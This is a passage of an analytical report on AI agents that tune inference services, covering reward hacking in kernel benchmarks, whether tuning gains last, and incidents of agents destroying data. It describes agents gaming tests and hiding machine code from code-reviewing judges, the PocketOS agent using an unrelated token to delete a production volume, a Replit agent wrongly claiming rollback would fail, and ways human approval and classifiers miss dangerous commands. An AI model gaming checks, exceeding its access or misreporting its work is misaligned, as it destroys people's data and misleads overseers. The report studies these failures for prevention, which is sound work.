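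| Lin and colleagues | Agents' submissions to NVIDIA's benchmark | 85.5% not flagged for reward hacking |

The reported rates differ so much because the studies count different things. Zhao and colleagues count every gain that fails to carry over as reward hacking, including a kernel that an agent honestly tuned to the visible tests. NVIDIA's figure covers only tricks that its checks detected, and an honest submission may still not be fast. The rate also depends on the prompt, the harness and the length of the run.

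Some agents may come to reward hack less without anyone training them to be honest. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own harnesses over many generations, and the researchers selected them by their scores on tasks other than kernel problems. Reward hacking on kernel problems fell over successive generations, though the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible.

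### A judge that hasn't seen the argument

Kamahori and colleagues gave VibeServe's judge a separate context because an agent that both writes and judges the code can quietly relax its standard to get a difficult change accepted. After hours of work, the agent may have filled its context with reasons why a small error doesn't matter. A judge with a fresh context reads the code and the test results without those reasons.

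Asking an agent to criticise its own work is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues tried this at random moments and after suspicious jumps in the score. The self-criticism cut reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent effect on a second benchmark and sometimes made things worse.

Zhang and colleagues had two outside judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, independently read the code of 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the other corrections. Both judges flagged the same six kernels. Human reviewers found that four were real hacks and that the other two only fixed the input size in advance, which is normal practice. Four out of 453 is reassuringly few, but the count excludes any hack that only one judge spotted. The team replaced the four hacks by asking the kernel-writing model for new kernels without showing it the test inputs.

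Agents can also get past a judge that reviews source code by hiding compiled code in it. Some agents at NVIDIA did this by putting machine code inside their programs as a long string of text. A separate judge also usually uses the test, baseline and workload that a person chose. If a chat test contains only short conversations, the judge may approve an engine that fails on long ones.

Giving the judge a fresh context doesn't remove the weaknesses it shares with the implementer. VibeServe ran the implementer, the judge and the performance evaluator on OpenAI's Codex, so if one misses a numerical error, the others may well miss it too. A judge built on a different model, with its own test inputs and its own timing run, would have a better chance of catching the error.

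## Whether a tuned system stays tuned

Even the best judge can confirm a speed-up only under the conditions it tested. Those conditions change when customers start to send longer questions, an engineer updates a driver, or the company moves the service to newer chips. Performance is lasting if the gain from tuning persists after the workload, software or hardware changes.

To find out, someone has to compare the tuned system with the original under the new conditions. Let *x*₀ be the original version, *x*₁ the tuned one and *c*ₜ the context at time *t*. The gain at that time is

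G(t) = f(x₁, cₜ) / f(x₀, cₜ).

Suppose tuning raises a service from 1,000 requests per second to 1,300, and a year later it handles only 700 because the requests have become longer. If the untuned version would now handle 540, tuning still gives a 30% gain. If the untuned version would also handle 700, the gain is gone. An operator can find out which is true only by testing the untuned version on the current requests, which is impossible if it has been deleted.

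The rising graph from Anthropic's weekend with the AMD rack shows that an agent kept finding faster versions during one run, but none of those versions was tested under different conditions. dstack's *Presets*, an announcement from a company that makes tools for deploying AI models, describes a similar climb. Over several linked sessions, an agent raised the output of a Qwen model on one AMD MI300X from 311 to 495 tokens per second. Every test used four users at a time, with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out, so the climb is evidence of a productive search under those conditions, but not that the gain would last with even one more user.

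### The deployment point

In an LMSYS blog post about infer-forge, the agent system for SGLang services, its developers explain why a result may not carry over. They describe a deployment as a chain of choices, from the model and its workload down to the chip, in which each choice limits the next. For example, a strict limit on waiting time may force a company to run prefill and decode on separate machines, which then need different settings.

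A company with three models, four kinds of traffic, three arrangements of machines, two software versions and two chips has 144 combinations, and each measurement covers only one. The developers warn that a patch that helps with one combination can hurt with another.

They ran into this problem in their own work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One engineer and a set of agents divided the project into 38 tasks covering four workloads: short prompts and long prompts in prefill, and fast replies and high output in decode. They finished with four separate serving profiles and rejected seven other approaches. They don't report how each profile performed on the other three workloads, so we can't tell how much slower a single compromise profile would have been.

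A deployed model's accuracy can also depend on how many requests it handles at once. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 in SGLang across several AMD machines. The model scored about 94% on school mathematics at every number of simultaneous requests they tested except 64, where it scored about 80%. AMD attributes the drop to rounding problems in its kernels for low-precision numbers, which only that batch size triggers. Tests with 32 and 128 requests would not have revealed the problem.

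### When the requests change

Suppose an agent changes a service so that it handles long requests 1.4 times as fast and short ones 0.9 times as fast. If long requests took a share *q* of the running time before the change, the whole service becomes

1 / (q/1.4 + (1 − q)/0.9)

times as fast. With *q* at 80%, the service gains 26%. If the customers change and *q* falls to 20%, the same code makes the service 3% slower than the original. It breaks even at 28%.

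An operator could easily watch for the wrong number, because the 28% refers to running time under the old version. The operator's dashboard shows running time under the new version, in which long requests take less time, so the break-even point there is 20%.

The gain in this example would survive a fairly large change in the mix of requests. If a long request originally took ten times as long as a short one, long requests made up about 29% of all requests at the start, and their share would have to fall below 4% before the change did harm overall. However, users who send short requests wait 11% longer from the first day.

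Real workloads can shift at least as far. One standard test in SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of serving speed uses requests of about 8,000 tokens and replies of about 1,000. Shan and colleagues collected roughly three months of their own firm's use of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and found a median request of 140,000 tokens and a median reply of 396.

With an unlimited cache, the engine could reuse earlier text for a median of 99.2% of each request, which would leave only about 1,100 new tokens in a request of median length. An engine tuned on the older test has to process 8,000 new tokens at a time. Storing and retrieving old text matters far more for coding agents, and an engine that can't do this well has to process 17 times as much input as before. These figures come from a single firm and assume an ideal cache, but they show that a service's requests can change greatly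 once its customers adopt agents.

No benchmark can fully cover such changes. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recorded sample of requests fully matches live traffic, and that a version that passed on yesterday's workload may fail on today's.

Liargkovas and colleagues tested TuxBot on running services but held each workload steady, so their experiments don't show whether its gains survive a change in workload. TuxBot adjusted Linux during 30 windows of five seconds each and then left its final settings alone for 20 more windows, so no gain had to last longer than 100 seconds. The evidence on changing workloads therefore comes mainly from comparisons between separate tests, such as the one in which the same PostgreSQL settings helped a mostly-read workload and hurt a mostly-write one. These comparisons show that a gain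 can disappear, but not how often it does in practice.

The TuxBot results show why an old measurement is a poor baseline. Under unchanged default settings, the p99 latency of YCSB, a database benchmark, rose from 4.8 milliseconds during the first 30 windows to 5.5 during the last 20, while Masstree's fell from 27.9 to 23.3. Both changed by about 15% within minutes.

### Moving to another machine

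A tuned system can slow down even when it moves to another machine of the same type. In *TUNA*, Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025) tuned PostgreSQL separately on 30 identically configured virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud, then tested the best configuration from each run on ten new machines with the same specification. Of the 30 configurations, 13 were unstable, meaning they ran well on some machines and badly on others. Some lost more than 70% of their speed.

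The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, stating that up to 63.3% of the winning configurations can lose 30% or more of their performance. The figure is probably higher because it compares each configuration with its own result during tuning, and so also counts configurations that were slower on every new machine.

The new machines were performing normally, although the team had first suspected slow hardware. The slowdown came from how PostgreSQL plans queries. Before running a query, it estimates how long several methods would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate. For one query in the test, the two leading methods had almost equal estimates, although one actually took about a hundred times as long. Under some settings, tiny differences between machines could change which method PostgreSQL picked. A tuner that happened to work on a machine where PostgreSQL always picked the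 fast method could not detect that the same settings might make the query slow on another machine.

TUNA, the team's remedy, tests each configuration on one machine, then the promising ones on a few more, and finally on ten. If the gap between the fastest and slowest machine exceeds 30% of the average, TUNA halves the configuration's score. Otherwise, it scores the configuration by its result on the slowest machine, after correcting for some of the noise.

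Testing on extra machines helps because a fault may appear on only a few of them. If a configuration runs badly on one machine in five, a test on a single machine has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and a test on ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

TUNA's configurations were slightly slower than those from ordinary tuning, but more stable. On the same database test, they averaged 1,925 transactions per second on new machines, compared with 1,989 for ordinary tuning on one machine. But the results of ordinary tuning varied three times as much, and two of its configurations were slower on average than PostgreSQL's defaults, which ran at about 850. Those two had reached 1,744 and 2,040 during tuning.

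TUNA used ten test machines for eight hours, while ordinary tuning used one. When Freischuetz and colleagues gave ordinary tuning as many trials as TUNA, it found even less stable settings, and TUNA's average speed was 9.2% higher. More searching on one machine evidently gives a tuner more chances to find settings that work only on that machine.

The tuner was a Bayesian optimiser, not an agent. An agent might learn from the manual that certain settings affect the choice of method. But an agent that tests its work on one machine can miss the same problem, and most of the agents in the earlier sections were tested on very few machines.

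Freischuetz and colleagues also measured performance on Microsoft's cloud for 68 weeks. Processors and disks were very steady, while memory, caches and operating-system tasks varied more. A machine that they rented for the whole period changed speed only slowly, and its history did not reveal the differences among the more than 43,000 machines that they rented briefly. Watching one server for a year therefore cannot replace testing on many.

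Some cheap cloud machines also slow down after heavy use. They come with credits for short bursts of speed, and in this study PostgreSQL lost more than half its speed when the disk credits ran out. If a tuning session ends before then, the service can't sustain the speed measured.

### Software updates and new chips

The software that a tuned system runs on can change every week. In February 2026, SGLang's developers merged support for a technique that lets AMD chips overlap work on two batches of requests, which should raise throughput. According to Shan and colleagues, a maintainer reported within days that the change had broken the project's automated tests and asked for it to be withdrawn and fixed. An agent's patch depends on the same shared code, although this example shows people breaking that code rather than an agent's gain fading.

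An update can also make a patch pointless without breaking it. A company that froze an agent's version of SGLang in February 2026 would have missed the large gains that the standard version made on the MI355X by May.

A new generation of chips can force a much larger rewrite. A compiler translates every kernel into the chip's instruction set, the list of basic operations the chip can carry out. Shan and colleagues describe the instruction set of AMD's MI455X as completely different from the MI355X's, so the two chips need separate kernels and tests. NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, however, have an instruction set very similar to the previous generation's.

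An agent tuning for the MI355X would have relied on several facts that don't hold for the MI455X. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64. It has one large cache instead of two cache levels, and a new unit that moves data into the chip's working memory. It also handles a 4-bit number format in which every 16 numbers share a scaling factor, while the MI355X supports only a format with groups of 32. A kernel closely fitted to the MI355X may have to be redesigned, not just recompiled.

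Some of the work should carry over to a new chip. Splitting attention into pieces to keep every core busy applies to any large chip, although the best number of pieces will differ. The old kernels also specify what the new ones must compute. A company that kept its tests and notes might repeat the job much faster, but nobody has published a comparison of the first tuning with a repeat.

In July 2026, the software for the MI455X was at an early stage. PyTorch's developers had merged code to build for the chip but had no machine to test it on. For the same reason, SGLang's nightly job built and published a version for the chip without testing it. AMD had hoped to run nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang by its event that month, but the expected date had moved to October.

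The shortage of test machines made this worse. AMD expected 2,000 more MI355X chips for its developers that month and 6,000 MI325X and MI355X chips later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's developers would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that NVIDIA's have. AMD also kept moving its test clusters from one cloud provider to another and took machines away from its vLLM team. Agents can write kernels for two chips as easily as for one, but each version has to be tested on the chip it was written for before anyone can trust it.

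### The missing follow-up study

A search found no studies that follow agent-tuned systems for weeks or months. Infer-forge's developers published four months of records, but these count tasks, 90 in all, and don't show whether the gains lasted. The 68-week cloud study measured machines, not tuned systems. Meta says its agent-written kernels are in production, but it hasn't reported how their gain changed over time.

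A convincing study would randomly divide several dozen live services into three equal groups. Agents would tune one group, experts would tune another in the same number of hours, and the third would be left alone. Without the expert group, a loss of speed after six months could mean only that all tuning becomes less effective over time. Agents might do worse than experts because they fit their work too closely to the test they can see, or better because they can test more conditions.

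The original version of each tuned service would keep handling a random 5% of the traffic, on similar machines, so that the researchers could calculate G(t) every week. If the tuned version is 1.3 times as fast, this adds only 1.5% to the machine time (0.05 × 0.3).

The researchers would also save samples of the requests and copies of the software, and test old and new in every combination. Here is an invented result for one service, with each figure showing how many times as fast the tuned version is as the original:

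| | January's software | June's software |
|---|---|---|
| January's requests | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| June's requests | 1.10 | 1.02 |

The change in requests caused most of the decline in this case, so the company should tune again for the new requests. If the software had been the main cause, the company might do better to drop the agent's patch and use the standard version. Running the same tests on ten machines instead of one would reveal settings as fragile as the PostgreSQL ones. The researchers should also log every later repair and the hours people spent on it, because a gain that lasts only with constant attention is worth less.

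### Catching a loss of speed

Without such a study, companies have to check their own systems. They can do this with regression tests, which engineers repeat after every change to make sure that what used to work still does. For a tuned service, these tests have to check the answers as well as the speed.

The test is most useful if it can block a change. Many projects run automated tests on proposed changes, and if a test is merge-blocking, the change can't enter the shared code until the test passes. Otherwise, developers can merge the change and deal with the failure later, or forget about it. AMD had aimed to give its chips at least 90% as many blocking tests in vLLM as NVIDIA's have by the July event, but Shan and colleagues report that its progress went sharply backwards that week because of unstable test clusters. Tests that automatically block changes that reduce speed were still being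 planned. Until then, an update that slows vLLM on AMD's chips can pass if its answers are correct.

Speed tests need a threshold to allow for noise. If the threshold is 3%, an update that slows the service by 1% will pass. Ten such updates in a row will also pass, though together they reduce its speed by 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Engineers can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed old one as well as with the one before it.

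A strict threshold causes false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of failing by accident, a company that tests 40 deployment points every night will get at least one false alarm on about a third of nights. Engineers who investigate too many false alarms will start to ignore them.

The measuring program can itself be wrong. An earlier version of SGLang's benchmark ignored the model's streamed reasoning text when measuring the wait for the first token and the amount of output. Infer-forge's developers nearly concluded from the resulting figures that the engine was slower, but an agent found a note about the bug in the records of an earlier task. In another task, a new kernel seemed to be 5.7% faster and its overall statistics looked stable, but a later check found that individual numbers were corrupt. A regression test that checks only averages would have missed the corruption.

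The main cost is machine time. A company that tested 20 deployment points every night, for half an hour each, on machines with eight GPUs would use 80 GPU-hours a night. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the price of an MI300X in dstack's example, that would cost about $58,000 a year. This is a small expense for a company with thousands of GPUs but far too much for one that runs a single server, which would do better to test only before an update.

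### Tuning again

If tuning is cheap enough to repeat, its gains don't have to last. A TuxBot session costs about $0.20 in model calls, so a company could afford to run one every day. After a modest change in conditions, the tuner can continue from its current or last stable settings instead of starting over. Liargkovas and colleagues rely on other researchers' methods to tell a real change from brief noise.

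Tuning requires more than model calls. TuxBot experiments on the live service for two and a half minutes, and whatever it tries affects users. Testing new settings on a copy avoids this but requires spare machines, ten if the company follows TUNA's example. New code costs far more, up to about $3,300 for one of VibeServe's engines, and someone has to check it again after every rewrite.

Whether another round of tuning is worthwhile depends on how long the gain will last. A $500 tuning run that saves $2,000 a month in machine costs pays for itself in about a week, so it loses money if the workload changes completely every few days. If the workload alternates between two patterns, such as chat by day and long reports by night, the company can keep two tuned versions and switch between them.

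An agent that looks after the same service for months may also change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's memory keeps changing even if its model stays the same. The paper introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for the ways this can make an agent less reliable. The agent may drop an important detail when it condenses old notes, confuse similar memories, or fail to revise a fact that has changed. A tuning agent could, for instance, keep applying a write-buffer rule it learned from a workload the service no longer has. Starting a new agent with no memory avoids such mistakes but also discards the useful lessons. Replacing the model can also cause new errors.

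### Records that name the machine

Tuning again is much easier if someone wrote down what the last round did and where. Infer-forge's developers say a finished task should leave behind the exact code and software versions, the container image, the deployment and workload settings, the commands, the results and the failed attempts. With these, another engineer or agent can rebuild both the baseline and the tuned version. Knowing what failed also helps the next agent avoid repeating it, although a method that failed on one chip may be worth trying again on a new one.

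dstack's open-source toolkit saves a similar record in a portable format, which the company calls a preset. A preset holds the settings used to serve the model, the benchmark result and the exact hardware that produced it. A user can export the settings as ordinary files, together with any patches the agent made, and deploy them elsewhere. Presets are still a preview, and dstack currently measures each one at a single number of simultaneous users. A record like that could miss a fault like the one that appeared only at 64 requests. dstack plans to measure a range of loads in a later version.

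Keeping the files usable can take much more work than storing them. dstack's agent reached 495 tokens per second by patching the source code of the software that served the model. A company that deploys this preset must either stay on the version the patches were written for and miss later fixes, or adapt the patches to each new release and measure the result again.

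## How an agent with access does damage

If an agent tunes a service badly, the service runs slowly, but someone can restore the old settings. The same access may also let the agent delete customers' records, spend the company's money or publish its secrets.

An agent does harm when it leaves something worse than if it had done nothing, which is different from merely leaving a job undone. GPT-5.3-Codex failed without doing harm when it set up AdaLoRA wrongly in DeployBench, because nobody depended on the machine. Some agents in InfraBench did harm by opening a database too early, which risked destroying the data they had to recover.

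An agent can also do harm while pursuing a goal the user really has. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, cites a case in which a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. The agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar, between two of the user's wallets.

That user could presumably move the money back. A change is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, but the expense and delay of doing so matter too. A company can revoke a leaked token in a minute, but it can't take back a customer list that strangers have already seen. Money that has been spent usually can't be recovered either. In another of Cyera's cases, a program stuck in a loop made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over one weekend and ran up a bill of $47,000, although no single call did noticeable damage.

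Whether a change is reversible can depend on how it is made. Until late April 2026, customers who deleted a storage volume (a disk in the cloud) on the hosting company Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel. If a program deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface for software, the deletion took effect immediately.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described on X what happened on a Friday afternoon in April:

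1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.
2. The agent chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
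4. It sent Railway's API one request, containing the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's identification number. The API carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live customer data. The backups that Crane could see disappeared with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored a backup, but it was three months old.

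Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April, while Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25". The 25th was a Saturday, so the 24th is almost certainly right.

A more important unknown is why a repair in staging reached a production volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A shared volume would explain it, but Crane's post doesn't make clear whether they had one.

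### How much data came back

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. Railway's answer came from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published after the recovery. The two disagree on several points:

| | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every Railway token has full rights | Narrower tokens existed, but this one had the widest scope |
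| Backups | On the same volume, so deleted with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite |
| Data | Latest recoverable backup three months old | All restored |

Railway's account of what happened to the data is better supported. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane, who wrote on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. He had contacted lawyers two days earlier, so he had no reason to flatter the company. Neither side has published a count of the records, and Tom's Hardware says only that the restoration was "apparently" complete.

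The early account of the data loss has been hard to correct. The Indian Express article *'No warning, no confirmation'* described significant gaps in the data, which was true at the time. But a month after the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev repeated the claim that some recent data was permanently lost.

Even a full recovery doesn't undo all the damage. The data came back about three days after the deletion, too late to help people who had come to a rental counter on Saturday. PocketOS's customers had also been re-entering bookings by hand, so somebody probably had to merge those bookings with the restored records.

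### What had to go wrong

The agent guessed that deleting the volume was a safe way to solve a login problem, and deleted it without checking.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules against this. The agent's later message cites a ban on guessing and a ban on destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of code. A request to delete a cloud disk isn't a git command, so the agent had to recognise that the same principle applied. An agent can obey a ban on guessing only if it recognises that it is guessing. Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so it isn't known why the guardrails didn't work.

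The agent's token allowed it to act on its guess and delete the volume. Abdelwahab says a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a customer can limit a project token to a single environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have protected the live data if the volume belonged only to production. But this token was for managing web domains, presumably those of the live service, so it may have needed access to production. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works. Crane also wants limits on what it can do there. A token that could change domains but not delete volumes would have stopped the agent, whichever environments it covered.

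Railway's API then deleted the volume immediately. Crane argues for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Asking for the word DELETE to be typed into a box wouldn't be enough, since an agent that can send a delete request can also do that. Railway instead added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, matching the one already on its website. That would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, but it would help less with an archive that nobody opens for a month.

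The backups determined how long the damage lasted, though they played no part in the deletion itself. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A copy on the same volume helps if someone corrupts a table, but not if the whole volume is deleted. PocketOS eventually recovered using a copy that the token couldn't reach.

### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had run a destructive command without being asked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as an on-the-record admission of guilt, and most of the headlines did the same.

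The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing from the text it is given. Here that was presumably the session log, the rules and a question from an angry user. The model can't inspect the computation that produced the delete command. Another model given the same log could have written much the same confession about an action it had never taken. The question also influences the answer, because a list of broken rules is the natural reply to someone who asks why you destroyed their data.

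The text also never mentions that the agent took a token from an unrelated file and used it for an unintended purpose. This was arguably the agent's worst step, and an honest investigator would have put it near the top. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details from the chatbot.

Some of the confession is still useful, because the log can confirm it. If the log contains no request for Railway's documentation, the agent didn't look it up during the session. But the log can't confirm what the agent says it guessed, because commands don't record beliefs. Any reasoning the agent wrote before it sent the deletion request would be better evidence, although even that may be incomplete. The best evidence would come from recreating the situation on a harmless copy and running it a few hundred times, with and without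 the stray token, or with the rules reworded. If the agent deleted the volume in 3% of runs with one wording and 0.1% with another, PocketOS would have evidence that the wording affected the risk, which the confession can't provide.

### Replit, Amazon and a lost television series

An agent's account of the damage can be wrong too. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from the programming platform Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. By his account, it then said that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it did. A user who trusted the agent might have given up on data that could be recovered.

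Halamish and Tokarev summarise a press report on two outages in 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In one of them, an Amazon coding agent was troubleshooting when it decided to "delete and recreate" part of a production environment, and a cost-analysis service was down for about 13 hours. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* identifies the agent as Kiro. Amazon publicly denied that AI was to blame and attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls.

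Both accounts could be true. An agent can choose a drastic repair after a person has given it too much access, as happened at PocketOS.

Engineers routinely delete and recreate test systems, because a script can rebuild them in minutes, and in most of the benchmarks in this field the evaluators discard the container at the end. Doing this is disastrous only when the system holds data or has users. An agent that has mostly seen disposable systems may be too ready to delete and recreate other systems, though nobody has shown that this explains what happened at Amazon or PocketOS.

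In the third case, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported on 14 October 2026 that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had erased the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. An agent may not have been involved, however. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, so the editors can redo the work, but Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) describes it as hundreds of days of work.

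TV4's position hardened during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. It first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that no independently acting agent was involved and that the main problem was a failed backup. By about three in the afternoon, TV4 was citing an investigation that blamed human error at Mastiff, not AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that finding as TV4's response to the story.

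The investigation reached its conclusion within hours, which isn't very reassuring, and TV4 has published no log. But the competing account rests only on Aftonbladet's unnamed sources. Since TV4's explanation is the only one anybody has put their name to, the case shouldn't count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

### Who is to blame

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the wider industry, which he says connects agents to live systems faster than it makes them safe. He says little about PocketOS's own role, except that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

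Others think Crane deserves more of the blame. In a post on Railway's forum titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a customer, sungkhum, asked whether the company would fix the weaknesses Crane had described. Another user replied that people who don't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine". A commenter at Tom's Hardware wondered why anyone would let an agent run volumeDelete.

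Their case is stronger than it may sound. Abdelwahab points out that the API treated the agent's request like one from any script. A tired engineer who pasted in the same line would have lost the same data. If TV4 is right, somebody at Mastiff lost a whole series with no agent involved, and the backup failed there too.

Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why and usually stops to ask for help after a mistake, whereas an agent tends to keep going. He offers no data for this, and his company benefits if people focus on the agent instead of the API. But one step at PocketOS doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. An engineer who couldn't log in to a staging system would rarely search unrelated files for another key and use it to delete a disk. An engineer might well have deleted the disk on the website, which would have left 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

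The critics are right about prevention but less convincing about the agent. Railway needed only days to change its API, and the delay it added protects customers from careless people and careless agents. But the delay doesn't make an agent less likely to use a key for an unauthorized purpose. If the stray token had belonged to a payment or email service, the result might have been impossible to undo.

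A fair test of whether agents are more careless than people would involve giving both the same staging fault, with the same token in the same file, and counting how many of each used the token. Neither side in the argument has such a comparison.

### 188 incidents out of how many?

Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an autonomous system did harm without any attacker. Deletion was the largest group, with 65 cases.

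The list shows that such accidents happen and what they look like. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody reports the runs in which an agent does its job and deletes nothing. Let *k* be the number of reported incidents, *s* the share of all incidents that become public and *N* the number of runs. The failure rate is

k / (sN).

Only *k*, the number of public reports, is known. If a tenth of incidents become public and there were 10 million runs, 188 reports imply one incident in about 5,300 runs. If one in a hundred becomes public and there were 10 billion runs, the rate is one in about 530,000. Halamish and Tokarev believe that *s*, the share of incidents that become public, is low, particularly for leaked secrets and excessive permissions, which companies can fix quietly or never notice.

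The number of incidents can rise without agents getting worse. The study found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep increase from December, which its authors link to the wide adoption of coding agents. Wider adoption also means more runs. If runs grew tenfold while incidents grew fivefold, the rate of incidents per run would have halved.

The count *k* is itself uncertain. The study's three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, perhaps because some incidents fall into more than one. It also lists three separate cases with a bill of exactly $47,000, which may be one story counted three times. Channel Dive reports a very different count by StackGen, which sells software for running IT systems. StackGen searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems.

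The individual reports also vary in quality. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the source is a Reddit post that is no longer online. Cyera and StackGen sell products to companies worried about such failures.

Even a tiny rate of destructive actions adds up over many sessions. If an agent does something destructive in one session out of 100,000, a developer who runs five sessions a day has a 1.8% chance of an incident within a year, and a company that runs 200 a day has a 52% chance (1 − 0.99999⁷³⁰⁰⁰). The company should therefore expect to need its backups, even though the developer could reasonably call the same agent safe.

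Benchmarks such as Incident-Arena count every run, but they give agents a broken system every time, so their damage rates don't apply to ordinary work. Hosting companies are better placed to measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so it could count the agent-requested deletions that customers cancel and divide by the number of agent sessions. It would first have to distinguish agents' requests from those made by scripts, which its API did not do in April.

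## What human oversight can catch

Railway's 48-hour delay lets a person step in after an agent has made a mistake. People can also step in earlier, by limiting what the agent can access before it starts and by approving or refusing individual steps while it works. When it finishes, they can review the result, and once the result is in service, they can monitor it and roll back to the old version if something goes wrong.

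### Limits on access

Many teams start by writing rules into the agent's instructions, but such rules don't enforce anything. The harness puts them in the same text as the task and the error messages, and the model produces its next command from all of it. Unless someone has built a separate check, nothing compares that command with the rules before it runs. Clear rules probably make bad commands rarer, but PocketOS had such rules, and Techzine concludes from its case that instructions to a model offer no guarantee.

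A credential is different because the server checks it. When an agent asks to delete a database, the server looks up what the credential permits and refuses if deletion isn't included, whatever the agent's reasoning. A separate backup protects data in a similar way. If the agent has no credential for the account that holds the backup, it can't delete the backup by mistake.

The limits have to cover every credential the agent can find, since PocketOS lost its volume through a token the agent found in an unrelated file. Someone other than the agent should set them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it.

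Access limits can rule out whole classes of damage, but they can't stop an agent from using a permitted action badly. An agent allowed to resize a cache can still choose a terrible size. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, which isolates the agent's tools, safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. This tempts engineers to issue overly broad access tokens, since a token that is too narrow holds up work the same day and an overly broad one may cause no trouble for years.

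### Approval of single steps

Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each tester's coding session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

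Anthropic also gave these commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, so an engineer in charge of a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a stricter classifier would catch more dangerous commands but interrupt more often. But the basic finding is plausible. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written for Anthropic's competitor Cursor, Gomes and McPeak say that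 people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this fatigue is real, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

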